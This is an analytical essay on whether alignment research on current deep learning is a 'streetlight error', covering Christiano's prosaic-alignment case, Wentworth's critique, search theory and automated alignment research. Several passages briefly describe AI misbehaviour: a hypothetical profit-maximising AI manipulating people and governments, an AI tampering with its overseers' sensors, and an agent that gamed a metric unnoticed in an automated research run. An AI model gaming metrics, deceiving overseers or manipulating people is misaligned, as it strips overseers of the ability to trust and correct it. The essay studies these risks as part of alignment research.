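# Is alignment research on current deep learning a streetlight error? The charge and the reply from urgency

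## The charge, the reply and what each assumes

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where looking is easiest instead of where the missing thing is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke in which a policeman helps a drunk look for his keys under a streetlight, then asks whether he is sure he dropped them there. The drunk says no, he lost them in the park, but the light is better here. Social scientists have used the story as a warning about method since at least 1964, when Abraham Kaplan called it "the principle of the drunkard's search". In AI safety, critics apply it to researchers who study today's AI systems in the hope of making much more powerful future systems safe.

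Those researchers work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. They ultimately worry about transformative AI, which means AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. (Many authors write about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, instead, but the difference seldom affects the argument.) Today's leading systems, including large language models (LLMs) such as the ones behind ChatGPT, come from deep learning. Engineers build a network of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, often billions of them. They run the network on examples, measure the error in its output, and repeatedly adjust every strength slightly to reduce it. Engineers don't write the rules that the finished network follows, so they can't simply read off what it has learned to pursue. Here, "current methods" means learning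 and search driven by growing computation and data, with deep learning at the centre. A "new method" is a route to transformative AI that needs some basic idea current methods lack.

### The streetlight charge

In premise form the charge runs as follows.

1. Researchers choose to study current methods because these are tractable: the systems exist, and experiments on them give results.
2. Current methods are not the likely route to transformative AI.
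3. So the work probably goes to waste.

Different critics argue for different parts of the charge. John Wentworth, whose *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) opens with the joke, addresses the motive, arguing that the field selects for people who work on easy things. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, has persistently defended the premise about the route. He expects the decisive systems to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he withdrew the word "plateau" but kept the view. He pointed out that chess engines get stronger with every release but still aren't going to take over the world, and that LLMs could likewise keep improving at some things while always lacking others that transformative AI requires.

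Even if current deep learning is not the likely route to AGI, it takes a further argument to show that alignment research on it goes to waste. Thane Ruthenis offered one in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). The old worry about AGI concerned systems that model the world and pursue goals in it as humans do, but with more processing power and alien values. Experiments on LLMs test whatever current training happens to produce. Anyone who applies findings about one class of system to the other assumes that the two overlap, and Ruthenis puts the burden of proof on them. The post compares LLM experiments to studying gorilla neurology, which would not help much in winning a moral argument against a human.

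A commenter objected that "nearly no data" went too far, because researchers could still learn a good deal from careful experiments on models built to show a particular flaw, even if the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots proved little about stronger systems. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate, but kept to the narrower point that an AGI need not share the limits of current systems' thinking. That point is a stronger objection to drawing comfort from LLMs than to developing alignment techniques on them, because a technique could transfer even where a reassuring observation does not. The charge therefore depends on a usually unstated assumption that little of the work on current methods would still help if a new method replaced them.

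The charge also needs more certainty than it first appears to. The drunk's mistake is to ignore something he knows. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a very short blog post, separates two situations that people confuse when they quote the joke. Searching under the lamp is self-deception if you know the wallet is in the dark alley, but if you don't know where it is, the lamp is a good place to start, as long as you are prepared to try the alley afterwards. So a critic needs good reason to think that deep learning won't lead to transformative AI, not just that it might not.

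Even that may not be enough. *Thoughts on AGI safety from the top* describes a decision to work on deep learning theory and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, "despite doubting that current algorithms will scale up to AGI". Someone can therefore accept the critics' forecast and still reject their conclusion. The motive in premise 1 matters even less to the outcome, since a person can pick the right problem for a lazy reason.

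Some critics also use "streetlight error" to mean that researchers pick the easy questions about current systems and leave the hard ones alone. That could be true even if deep learning led straight to transformative AI, and no argument about dates would answer it. The urgency reply answers only the charge that researchers are studying the wrong kind of AI.

### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

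The main early statement of the reply is *Prosaic AI alignment*, an essay that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published in November 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AI that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Its builders would take familiar techniques, give them far more computing power, and adjust the settings until they worked. "Prosaic" refers only to how the AI is built, and Christiano had superhuman systems in mind. Researchers in prosaic alignment assume AI of this kind and so work with current machine learning.

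Christiano thought such an AI would be hard to align because its makers would probably train it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The score has to be something a computer can calculate, such as profit, rather than what the shareholders really want. He imagined an organisation run by software and trained to maximise profit. While it is weak, the law can restrain it and its owners can benefit. As it grows more capable, it could outcompete human firms, influence governments and manipulate people, and nobody would have a ready way to make it represent its owners instead. Developers could agree to keep their systems under tight control, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage.

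This is the background to his impatience with the idea of crossing that bridge when we come to it. If prosaic AGI is plausible, he argued, we may already know what the bridge looks like. If people find they can do no useful work on it now, that is itself a problem, and waiting will not necessarily solve it.

Christiano put the chance that we will build prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent. He saw no convincing argument against the possibility, and he thought that over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had been surprisingly successful compared with approaches that required an understanding of how to think. He also thought that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way that AGI might work could easily have put 10 to 20 percent on the same cluster of possibilities. These figures don't come from a model, but he needed only a floor of 10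 percent, because he had two further reasons for arguing that prosaic AGI should probably be the *largest* focus of alignment research.

One reason was that whatever AGI people eventually build will probably use many of the techniques a prosaic AGI would use, so people will have to deal with any difficulties those techniques create for alignment either way. He also thought that working with a concrete model is one of the best ways to make progress, even for a researcher who is sure that at least one big change of outlook is still to come. Three years later he was more guarded. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, an interviewer asked what would follow if prosaic AI did not lead to AGI. He answered that his solution might be "totally useless", or it might share subproblems with the one people would need. He leaned towards the second possibility. Even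 aligning expert systems, which are older programs that apply hand-written rules, seemed to him to require much of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn. He also expected learning to play some part in powerful AI, whatever other techniques were used with it.

Christiano's remaining reason was timing. He argued that alignment research matters more if powerful AI arrives relatively soon, and guessed that it matters perhaps ten times more per hour if AI arrives within 15 years. He also argued that powerful AI is much more likely to be prosaic if it arrives soon. Someone who gives prosaic AGI a modest chance overall should give it a larger chance if AGI is only a decade away, because a decade leaves little time to find a new basic idea and build on it. Writing in 2016, Christiano thought that if prosaic AGI was possible at all, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level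 AI within 10 to 20 years, or between 2026 and 2036.

None of this would help if the work could not be done in advance. Christiano claimed that the problem was already nearly as tractable as it would be with prosaic AGI in hand. In his view, having the finished system might make researchers several times more efficient, but it would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem. The alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details that developers would learn along the way, such as the exact network design or the tricks that make training stable. Finding an approach that worked under even one setting of those details would already be a large step.

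He backed this with a calculation for the worst case, in which some unknown detail has several possible values and each needs an entirely different approach to alignment. A researcher who bets on the most likely value, with probability *p*, does useful work with probability *p*. Knowing the value in advance would make the work certain to be useful, so it multiplies the work's expected value by at most 1/*p*. With four equally likely network designs, the factor is four.

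A reader objected that the formula should use the least likely possibility, because that discovery would redirect the most effort. Christiano replied that he had in mind the first extra unit of effort, which goes to the most likely possibility, and he granted that an unlucky bet could leave the actual impact radically lower. So the bound holds only on average. It also covers only possibilities that researchers can already list. That is reasonable for prosaic AGI, which by definition involves no conceptual surprises, but it means the bound doesn't address worries about an idea that nobody has had yet.

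Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on the theory of aligned AI for years, objected from the other side. They tended to think that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, since one has to rule out every way that anybody might solve it. If MIRI was right, he wanted to know, because nobody could then catch up on alignment after building prosaic AGI, and avoiding catastrophe would depend on coordination between developers. Strong evidence that the problem was infeasible might persuade AI researchers to change course, and people would get that evidence by trying to solve the problem and finding out why they couldn't.

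### The urgency reply

Christiano's reason from timing later became an argument that people use by itself against the streetlight charge. Its premises are these.

1. If current methods are sufficient for transformative AI, they will succeed soon.
2. Other routes take longer.
3. Cases where transformative AI comes early receive less alignment work in total, so one more hour does more good there.
4. Work for the late cases can wait.

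The conclusion is that the current-methods case deserves more effort now than its probability alone would earn it.

The first two premises assume that current methods improve largely through more computation and data, which money can buy, while a new method requires somebody to have the idea first. The third depends on diminishing returns, since early researchers take the most promising problems and later ones find less left to do. An hour of work today therefore adds less if the world has thirty years, when many people will get to the important questions anyway, than if it has five and less work will get done in total. The fourth premise would fail if preparing for a new method took decades of research that had to be done in sequence, because then the long wait would not be spare time.

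Nothing on this list contradicts the critics' claim that current methods are not the likely route. Suppose, for illustration, that current methods have a one in five chance of sufficing, that an hour of work does five times as much good in that case as in the other, and that no work carries over between the two. An hour spent on current methods is then worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, and an hour spent on a new method is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A person can therefore accept every forecast the critics make and still choose to work on LLMs. But the result still depends on how likely current methods are to suffice. If the chance is one in twenty, the values become 0.25 and 0.95, so a critic who is confident enough about the route can defeat the reply using its own reasoning.

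The premise that other routes take longer is the one Christiano was least sure of. His 2016 claim that early AGI is especially likely to be prosaic implies a mild version of it. By the rules of probability, if an early date makes the prosaic route more likely, then the prosaic route makes an early date more likely than the alternatives do. Yet when AI Impacts asked him in 2019 to imagine learning that prosaic AI would not lead to AGI, he said that his expectations about dates would shift a lot, but that he had no strong view about the direction. Scott Alexander questions the same premise in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Even if AGI needs another advance as big as LLMs or deep learning itself, he estimates about a 25 percent chance of getting that advance within three to five years.

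In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that a new method could go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence with as little as 0 to 30 person-years of research. If he is right, people who put off preparing for the new method until it looks relevant will have almost no time left to prepare, which undermines the premise that this work can wait.

The dispute began when only a minority bet on prosaic AGI, and Christiano could defend that bet by claiming only that prosaic AGI was more than 10 percent likely. Byrnes, who still bets against it, estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that probably over 95 percent of people in AI alignment, safety and governance now see LLMs as being on a continuous path to superintelligence.

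Each premise comes down to something that one can try to estimate, and the estimates build on one another in roughly this order.

| Premise | Step that tests it |
|---|---|
| Charge: researchers choose current methods because they are tractable | Telling a justified choice of easy problems from a streetlight error |
| Charge: current methods are not the likely route | Estimating how likely current methods are to produce transformative AI |
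| Reply: current methods, if sufficient, succeed soon | Estimating how the date depends on the method |
| Reply: other routes take longer | Estimating how the date depends on the method |
| Reply: early cases receive less total work | Working out what an hour of work is worth in each case |
| Charge: the work probably goes to waste | Estimating how much of today's work would carry over to a new method |
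| Reply: work for late cases can wait | Deciding what can wait and how to divide the work |

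## Telling a justified choice of easy problems from a streetlight error

O'Toole (2013), in the mailing-list post *Joke*, traced the joke about the drunk back at least as far as the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924, forty years before Kaplan named the drunkard's search. In that version, a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square tells a policeman that he lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue. The man may have started in the right place, even though he is always the fool of the story. We can work out when this is so by using a result from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things.

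### When the lamp is the right place to start

Suppose an object lies in one of several places and can't move. The searcher has some idea of how likely each place is, how often a look there would miss the object even if it were there, and what a look costs. Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, asked which order of looks keeps the expected cost lowest. The answer is to look next wherever this figure is greatest:

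chance the thing is there × chance of finding it if it is there ÷ cost of looking

After each failed look, the searcher lowers the chance assigned to that place, raises the others correspondingly, and recalculates the figures. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits the statistician David Blackwell with finding the same rule independently.

Suppose the drunk thinks his keys are in the park with probability 0.8 and under the lamp with probability 0.2. A ten-minute search would find them 90 percent of the time if they are under the lamp, but only 5 percent of the time if they are in the dark park. His chance of finding them in ten minutes is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 if he searches under the lamp and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 if he searches the park. He should start under the lamp, even though he thinks the keys are four times as likely to be in the park.

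If he spends ten minutes in each place, his chance of finding the keys within twenty minutes is 0.22 whichever place he searches first, but starting under the lamp makes him much more likely to find them in the first ten.

Black's proof extends this to any number of looks. Black draws each look as a triangle whose base is its cost and whose height is the chance that it finds the object. Every plan worth considering contains the same triangles, because a searcher who gives up on a place for good might search elsewhere forever. Plans differ only in the order of the triangles. The expected cost is lower when the chance of having found the object rises faster, so the steepest triangles, which have the highest chance per unit of cost, should come first.

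Suppose he searches under the lamp for ten minutes and finds nothing. Either the keys are there and he overlooked them, which had a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or they are in the park, which had a probability of 0.8. The chance that they are in the park is now 0.8 / 0.82, or about 98 percent. The table gives his chance of finding the keys in the next ten minutes at each stage of the search.

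| Searches that have failed so far | Next ten minutes under the lamp | Next ten minutes in the park |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.180 | 0.040 |
| One under the lamp | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| One under the lamp, sixteen in the park | 0.048 | 0.047 |

After one failed search under the lamp, he should go to the park. A second look under the lamp becomes worthwhile only after he has searched in the dark for another two hours and forty minutes.

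The drunk can go wrong in two ways. He can search where the keys cannot be, in which case he has no chance of finding them however good the light is, or he can keep searching under the lamp after a proper search has failed. With these detection rates, he should look under the lamp first even if he thinks the keys are probably elsewhere, as long as there is more than about a 5 percent chance that they are under it. By the same reasoning, a critic who gives current methods a 20 percent chance of leading to transformative AI has not yet shown that it was a mistake to start with them.

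A research field has many searchers, and the best place for one person to search may not be the best place for all of them. Suppose two people search for the same ten minutes, and each might spot what the other misses. If both search under the lamp, their chance of success is 0.198. If one of them searches the park instead, it is 0.22. Someone can therefore agree that the lamp was the right place to start and still object that too many people are searching there.

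### Do researchers move on?

The best evidence on how scientists behave comes from genetics, where researchers can list everything there is to study. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and most research concerns a small minority of them. Dunham (2018) called this pattern a streetlight effect in *Human genes*, a commentary on a study that had tried to explain it.

*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) used a statistical model to predict how many papers had appeared on each gene from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological features. Across 12,948 genes, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Fifteen features, including the length of the gene and the amount of its protein in cells, accounted for nearly all of the model's predictive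 power. Scientists had already suspected that all fifteen affect how easy a gene is to study by traditional methods. Early choices also persisted, with the 16 percent of genes that had appeared in print by 1991 accounting for 49 percent of the literature in 2015.

This could be harmless if the easy genes were also the important ones, and to some extent they are. The genes with the most attention were three to five times more likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to some human trait in surveys of whole genomes, but the gap in attention was about thirteenfold. This suggests that importance doesn't fully explain the attention, though attention need not be exactly proportional to importance.

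A sharper test is whether researchers still choose familiar problems when their tools also reach the neglected ones. Modern instruments can measure the activity of almost every gene in one experiment. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 148 studies that had done this. Together, the studies had found 18,295 genes whose activity changed in at least one experiment. Their titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of these, mostly genes that were already well studied, and later papers that cited the studies did little to correct the imbalance. Nearly every gene made the longer list, so being on it can't mean much and the scientists had to choose somehow, but they chose mostly familiar genes. Fear of getting fewer citations would not have justified this, because papers on less popular genes have generally been cited more since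 2001, though a gene's popularity seems to make no difference for whole-genome studies.

*Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, from June 2026, describes attention to human genes as still highly uneven and attributes the unevenness partly to biological properties that make some genes easier to experiment on.

In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues set out to measure whether searching under the streetlight does any harm. Their explanation of the effect doesn't assume that anyone is foolish. *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023) notes that the search for the keys is a simple case of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines and can learn which pays best only by playing them. Hoelzemann and colleagues put several gamblers in front of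 the same machines and let them all see the results.

In one of their examples, five people choose among five projects over two rounds. Each project has a 70 percent chance of being worth nothing, a 10 percent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 percent chance of being worth 15. Any number of people can share a project without reducing its value. If nobody knows any project's value at the start, each person tries a different project in the first round, and they all take the best one in the second. Each person's expected total is about 14.6.

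Now suppose everyone is told beforehand that a particular project is worth 6. An untried project is worth 3.6 on average, so trying one means giving up 2.4 in the first round. In return, the explorer gets a 20 percent chance of finding a project worth 9 more in the next round, which is worth only 1.8 to them. So everyone takes the safe 6 twice and ends up with 12. If they had agreed to share out the four unknown projects, they could have averaged about 15.4. The information itself was useful, but the group loses because each explorer bears the whole loss from exploring, while a discovery would benefit all five.

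People behaved much like this in a laboratory experiment, where 180 participants, in groups of five, looked for gems inside five mountains. When the experimenters revealed a middling gem at the start, the share of unknown mountains that a group explored fell by 39 percentage points. In rounds where a top gem existed, the group was 56 percent less likely to find it than a group that started with no information. Revealing a low-value gem did no such harm. The middling gem lowered average earnings by only about 5 percent, so a group can miss most of its breakthroughs and hardly notice that anything is wrong.

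Hoelzemann and colleagues then studied the genetics of 5,519 diseases, comparing those with only weak genetic leads by 2000 with those for which researchers had found a moderately promising gene. The diseases with the better early lead were 11 percentage points less likely to see a breakthrough, and their breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer on average. The paper's headline estimates are larger, at 16 points and nearly three years. In Tangier disease, a rare disorder that leaves very little HDL cholesterol in the blood, scientists found a moderate link to one gene in 1982 and focused on it until the real cause was found in a different gene in 1999. Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, had only weak early leads, and scientists had found its cause by 1991.

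The delay might arise because a disease with one middling gene has no better gene to find. Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. Scientists tend to start with genes that also occur in mice, because mouse experiments are cheap, and it is close to chance whether those genes turn out to be middling for a particular disease. The delay remained when the researchers relied only on that variation, and it also remained among diseases for which somebody eventually found a strong gene. Competition weakened the effect, which did not appear in the diseases that attracted the most scientists and vanished in the laboratory when only one player could profit from each mountain.

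This could plausibly happen in alignment research, where people share results freely, follow-up work earns credit, and someone who spends two years on an idea that fails bears the loss personally. But nobody has measured the effect there, and measuring it would be hard because no database records when alignment researchers have found the right answer.

### Wentworth's account of the field

*The Field of AI Alignment* offers a story about two imaginary newcomers on short grants rather than measurements. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, including things its overseers can't see for themselves. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other so that a human can judge who is right. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, realises she has no way to tackle it and moves to technical governance. Bob has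 some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he keeps going. His funders keep funding him, since they can easily see that he is making progress on something but can hardly measure its effect on humanity's survival. If this happens across a whole field, most of its members will end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

Wentworth thinks AI companies choose theories in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI but needs a safety strategy, either for appearances or out of honest concern. One prominent thinker's views imply that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while another's, read loosely, might sometimes permit it. The executive makes the more permissive theory official, and the version that spreads through the company supports racing even more than the original did.

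Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because he also sees individual researchers turn away from hard problems. Carol, another imaginary researcher on latent knowledge, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on, which would make some failures undetectable. She briefly wonders whether anyone could do without trustworthy sensors, but she sees nowhere to begin, so she flinches and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she might justify the choice by saying that her simpler version is useful progress at the margin, or that her work will make near-term AIs safe enough to solve the hard part themselves. Most often, he says, she doesn't think about it, because her friends treat the work as useful.

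The post assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and links to other people's arguments for that claim. Wentworth says he isn't trying to convince anyone who disagrees. He also grants that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on, since under his selection model researchers would crowd into them either way.

Many of the replies addressed the claim he had set aside. One commenter reported that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew claimed to be working on the big problem, and judged that about 90 percent of them were doing work that looked good by that standard. If the post were right, the commenter added, Wentworth should be able to talk them out of it. A defender of the post answered that people rarely insist that their research will solve alignment, and instead fall back on saying that it is valuable, perhaps as part of a larger solution. But it is hard to design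 a useful part of a solution whose details nobody knows, and in the defender's view these researchers have not done the work to show that their part would fit.

Another reader, who had some sympathy with the charge, compared the situation to the history of language models. Older researchers had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real understanding, a view that now looks wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, nobody could tell whether it was a first step towards AGI or an amusement. Interpretability might be in the same position now. Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability. He thought it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times more time than the world seems to have. This is a big exception to his complaint, because interpretability researchers mostly study current networks, so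 he can't think that studying today's AI is a mistake in itself.

Some commenters thought the post warned against the wrong danger. One argued that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so most of them must be wrong, and someone who insists on tackling the hard parts may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a hopeless approach. This commenter guessed that such stubbornness had historically been as large a problem as streetlighting. Another objected that Alice, in the story of Alice and Bob, may just have given up at the first obstacle, because theoretical objections to a method in the worst case don't rule out a patched-together version that works in practice.

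The comments offer only anecdotes about whether people really flinch. One reader doubted it because the field rewards people who point out new difficulties. Another had met 100 to 200 AI safety people in about two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable things.

The urgency reply gives a short deadline as a reason to work on current methods, but for one critic of the field it is a reason against working on the easy parts. This critic accepted that streetlighting can be a good way to run a large science that doesn't yet have agreed foundations, and even expected the alignment field of 2024 to solve the real problems that way eventually, but thought it would take far too long.

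Black's rule helps a little. When every look takes the same time, following it also gives the best chance of finding the keys by any particular time, so a deadline alone doesn't give the drunk a reason to move to the park sooner. It only makes staying too long under the lamp more harmful. But Black's proof assumes that each further look in a place is worth less than the one before. Hard research can break this assumption, because it may take years of preparation before there is any chance of success. One commenter pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went for years without publishable results on their main questions. For problems like that, one has to compare whole research programmes, because comparing only the next short stretch of work will always favour the easier problem.

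### Motives and missing feedback

Even if Wentworth is right about why Bob works on debate, the work could still be good, because Black's rule doesn't take the searcher's motive into account. By the same rule, Alice's decision was also reasonable. Her problem may have been very likely to matter, but her own chance of solving it was close to zero, so the product of the two probabilities was too.

Wentworth's proposed remedy fits this reading. He wants to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past the doctorate, who in his experience see footholds where others see a blank wall. In the terms of the example, he would send people into the park who can see in the dark. (He blames the present situation largely on recruiting through university clubs. Someone from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, replied that undergraduates made up only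 about 20 percent of its recent participants.)

The selection story does undermine any argument from popularity. If funders keep Bob and lose Alice regardless of the merits, a problem's popularity among researchers is poor evidence that it deserves the effort.

Missing feedback does more damage, because it affects the step at which the drunk should move on. After ten minutes, the drunk knows that he hasn't found his keys. Bob has papers, tools and better scores, but nothing he can observe today would reliably distinguish work that will make a superhuman AI safe from work that won't. A searcher who can't recognise a failed search has no reason to revise any probabilities, so the lamp's figure stays at 0.18 and someone who follows the rule faithfully never leaves.

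Medicine has made this kind of mistake. Discover's *Why scientific studies are so often wrong* describes drugs that doctors gave to heart-attack patients to smooth out their heartbeats. Cardiologists concentrated on irregular heartbeats, which they could measure immediately, and overlooked whether the patients lived. In the early 1990s they realised that the drugs were killing about 56,000 patients a year. They could eventually correct the error because deaths are easy to count. Nobody can yet run the corresponding check on an AI far more capable than any that exists, and if such an AI is badly misaligned, its first failure might leave us no chance to learn from it.

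Theorists face this problem too, because they also need some way to tell useful results from useless ones. Several of Wentworth's readers complained that abstract work on alignment gives even fewer signs of whether it is leading to anything useful.

### The wrong AI or the wrong problem

Much of Wentworth's complaint is that researchers are working on the wrong problem, not that they are studying the wrong kind of AI. Carol's difficulty with tampered sensors arises for a very capable language model as much as for any other AI. Nate Soares made a similar complaint in 2022 after reviewing a series of research plans. He asked whether each plan dealt with what he calls the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment fails to keep up, and found that most avoided the problem or assumed it away. Yet he explicitly endorsed work on other real problems,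 and thought better interpretability tools were worth building even if they didn't solve this one.

A research programme can make either mistake without the other. A researcher might work on the hardest problem that deep learning poses, and a new method might then make it irrelevant. Another might pick an easy problem that powerful AI will pose whatever its design.

### Does automation make the lamp brighter?

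In 2026 AI agents began to do alignment research, and they have done best where people had already supplied a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between what the strong model learns this way and what it would have learned from correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, they closed 97 percent of the gap after 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000. They outperformed human researchers on the same problem.

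In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The project used public benchmarks, which already measure many such failures. Agents proposed training methods and data, tested them, and looked for changes that improved several safety scores without much loss of general ability.

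Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents found fixes for all ten of the failures they worked on. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not optimised for, in simulated conversations designed to bring out misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests. But they worked on current kinds of models and on failures that people already knew how to measure.

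Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), also from August, asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The test contains 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences, and the authors estimate that human researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the standard error on that result is about five percentage points, so the model's advantage over guessing is modest and uncertain.

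A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the humans nor the model had much chance to think. The commenter estimated that the humans spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said the model wrote very little and could not search the web. A more fundamental problem is that Baig and colleagues scored models by agreement with experienced researchers, because nobody knows which proposals would have made AI safer. If those researchers are all making the streetlight error, a model with a perfect score would make it too.

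Even when a problem has a score, the score can mislead. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs by a team at Arcadia Impact. In one run, an agent spent some of its time gaming the metric, and a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice. In another, the agents immediately reached the maximum score, which the team had not intended.

So automation does seem to favour measurable problems, at least for now. It makes searching faster and more likely to succeed, but mainly on those problems. By the search rule, that is a reason to work on them first, and automation should also exhaust them sooner. Wen and colleagues say that alignment has far more promising directions than people to follow them. If agents take over the well-specified problems, people can spend their time on the others. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated experiments could also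 improve the methods people need for checking less measurable work, such as supervising AIs on tasks too hard for humans to judge unaided.

It is less clear that any of this would make research easier on the kind of AI that worries Byrnes. Agents can run thousands of experiments on language models but none on a kind of AI that nobody has built. If they make research on current methods much easier and leave research on a new method about as hard as before, the rule will favour current methods more strongly, even if nobody has become more confident that transformative AI will come from those methods.

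### Signs of a streetlight error

A better way to tell a justified choice from a streetlight error is to look at how people in a research programme treat the figures in the search rule and what they do when a search fails. A problem's ease or popularity proves little either way, and one can seldom observe a researcher's motives.

- They never estimate the chance that their problem matters. The chance needn't be high (with the keys, 5 percent was enough), but nobody can revise an estimate that nobody has made.
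- They can't describe a result that would make them stop. For work on current methods, this should include evidence about how transformative AI will arrive as well as the outcome of their own experiments.
- Their scores keep improving while an independent check does not, or the scores have reached the top of the scale and the work continues unchanged. Cardiologists could have looked at survival much earlier.
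- They produce a new justification whenever someone refutes the old one, and their plans stay the same. A good programme can have several justifications, so the warning sign is that losing one makes no difference to what they do.
- They report successes and leave failures in the drawer. One of Wentworth's readers recommended writing up work that got nowhere, since otherwise the next person has no way of knowing that someone has already searched there.
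- New tools make a neglected area cheaper to explore, and they carry on where they were, as geneticists did when their instruments lit up the whole genome.

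## Estimating how likely current methods are to produce transformative AI

Any estimate depends on what counts as a current method. The claim that larger versions of today's chatbots will be enough to produce transformative AI is much bolder than the claim that some form of machine learning will be, and people on both sides of the dispute shift between the two claims.

### How wide a definition

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), safety researchers at Google DeepMind, defined the "current paradigm" because planning for AGI required them to assume something about how people would build it. Their definition rests on three ideas: more computation and data produce progress, learning and search turn those resources into ability, and new algorithms make the conversion more efficient. (Search here means trying many moves or answers and keeping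 the best, as a Go program does.) The definition also includes what is built around a model, such as software that lets an LLM use tools or act as an agent.

This assumption is broad. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (July 2025), Filan asked Albanie, a co-author of the paper, whether the assumption would fail if developers stopped using transformers, the network design behind today's LLMs. Albanie said it would not. He thought that even evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by random variation and selection, would in some sense fit. His examples of leaving the paradigm were copying human brains into software and building systems out of logic, with no central role for learning.

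Filan pointed out that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research directions. Albanie agreed that DeepMind's assumption was among the looser ones in its plan. Filan then suggested that an ideal probabilistic reasoner that improved with more computation might well fit the definition. Albanie replied that such a system would force DeepMind to revisit some parts of its plan quite heavily. So the assumption could be true even if some of the research that relied on it proved useless.

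The same looseness could obscure much of the dispute. The brain-like AI that Byrnes expects would learn a model of the world and plan with it. That counts as learning and search, so on a broad reading of DeepMind's definition, he is predicting that the current paradigm will continue. But this AI's learning algorithm would differ from an LLM's, which matters to anyone deciding which systems to study.

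| Definition of current methods | What would count as leaving them | Work the definition justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: LLMs with today's design and training recipe, made larger | A new network design or a new stage of training | Detailed study of existing models |
| Middle: deep learning at scale, with new designs and recipes allowed | A basic idea about learning or thinking that deep learning lacks | Techniques for trained networks in general |
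| Wide: any learning and search that improves with computation | Brain emulation, or logic without learning | General work on supervising systems that learn |

The middle definition of "current methods" is the useful one for judging the streetlight charge. Almost nobody expects developers to change nothing, so the narrow definition makes the charge too easy to prove. The wide definition makes it almost impossible to prove, but gives researchers little help in choosing what to work on.

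### Will current methods hit a wall?

Shah and colleagues identify two ways their assumption could fail. Current methods could nearly stop producing progress before AI becomes capable of severe harm, or a new method could displace them. The paper makes three claims against each possibility.

Against a wall:

1. Growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven AI's long-run progress.
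2. All three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for another five years.
3. That growth will keep producing meaningful gains in ability.

Against displacement:

4. Current methods have a large head start in expertise and investment.
5. While they keep delivering, people have less incentive to invest in alternatives.
6. No mature alternative shows similar promise or similarly rapid progress.

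The historical claim has the best support. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling about every eight months. Models' errors in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as developers increased resources about a millionfold.

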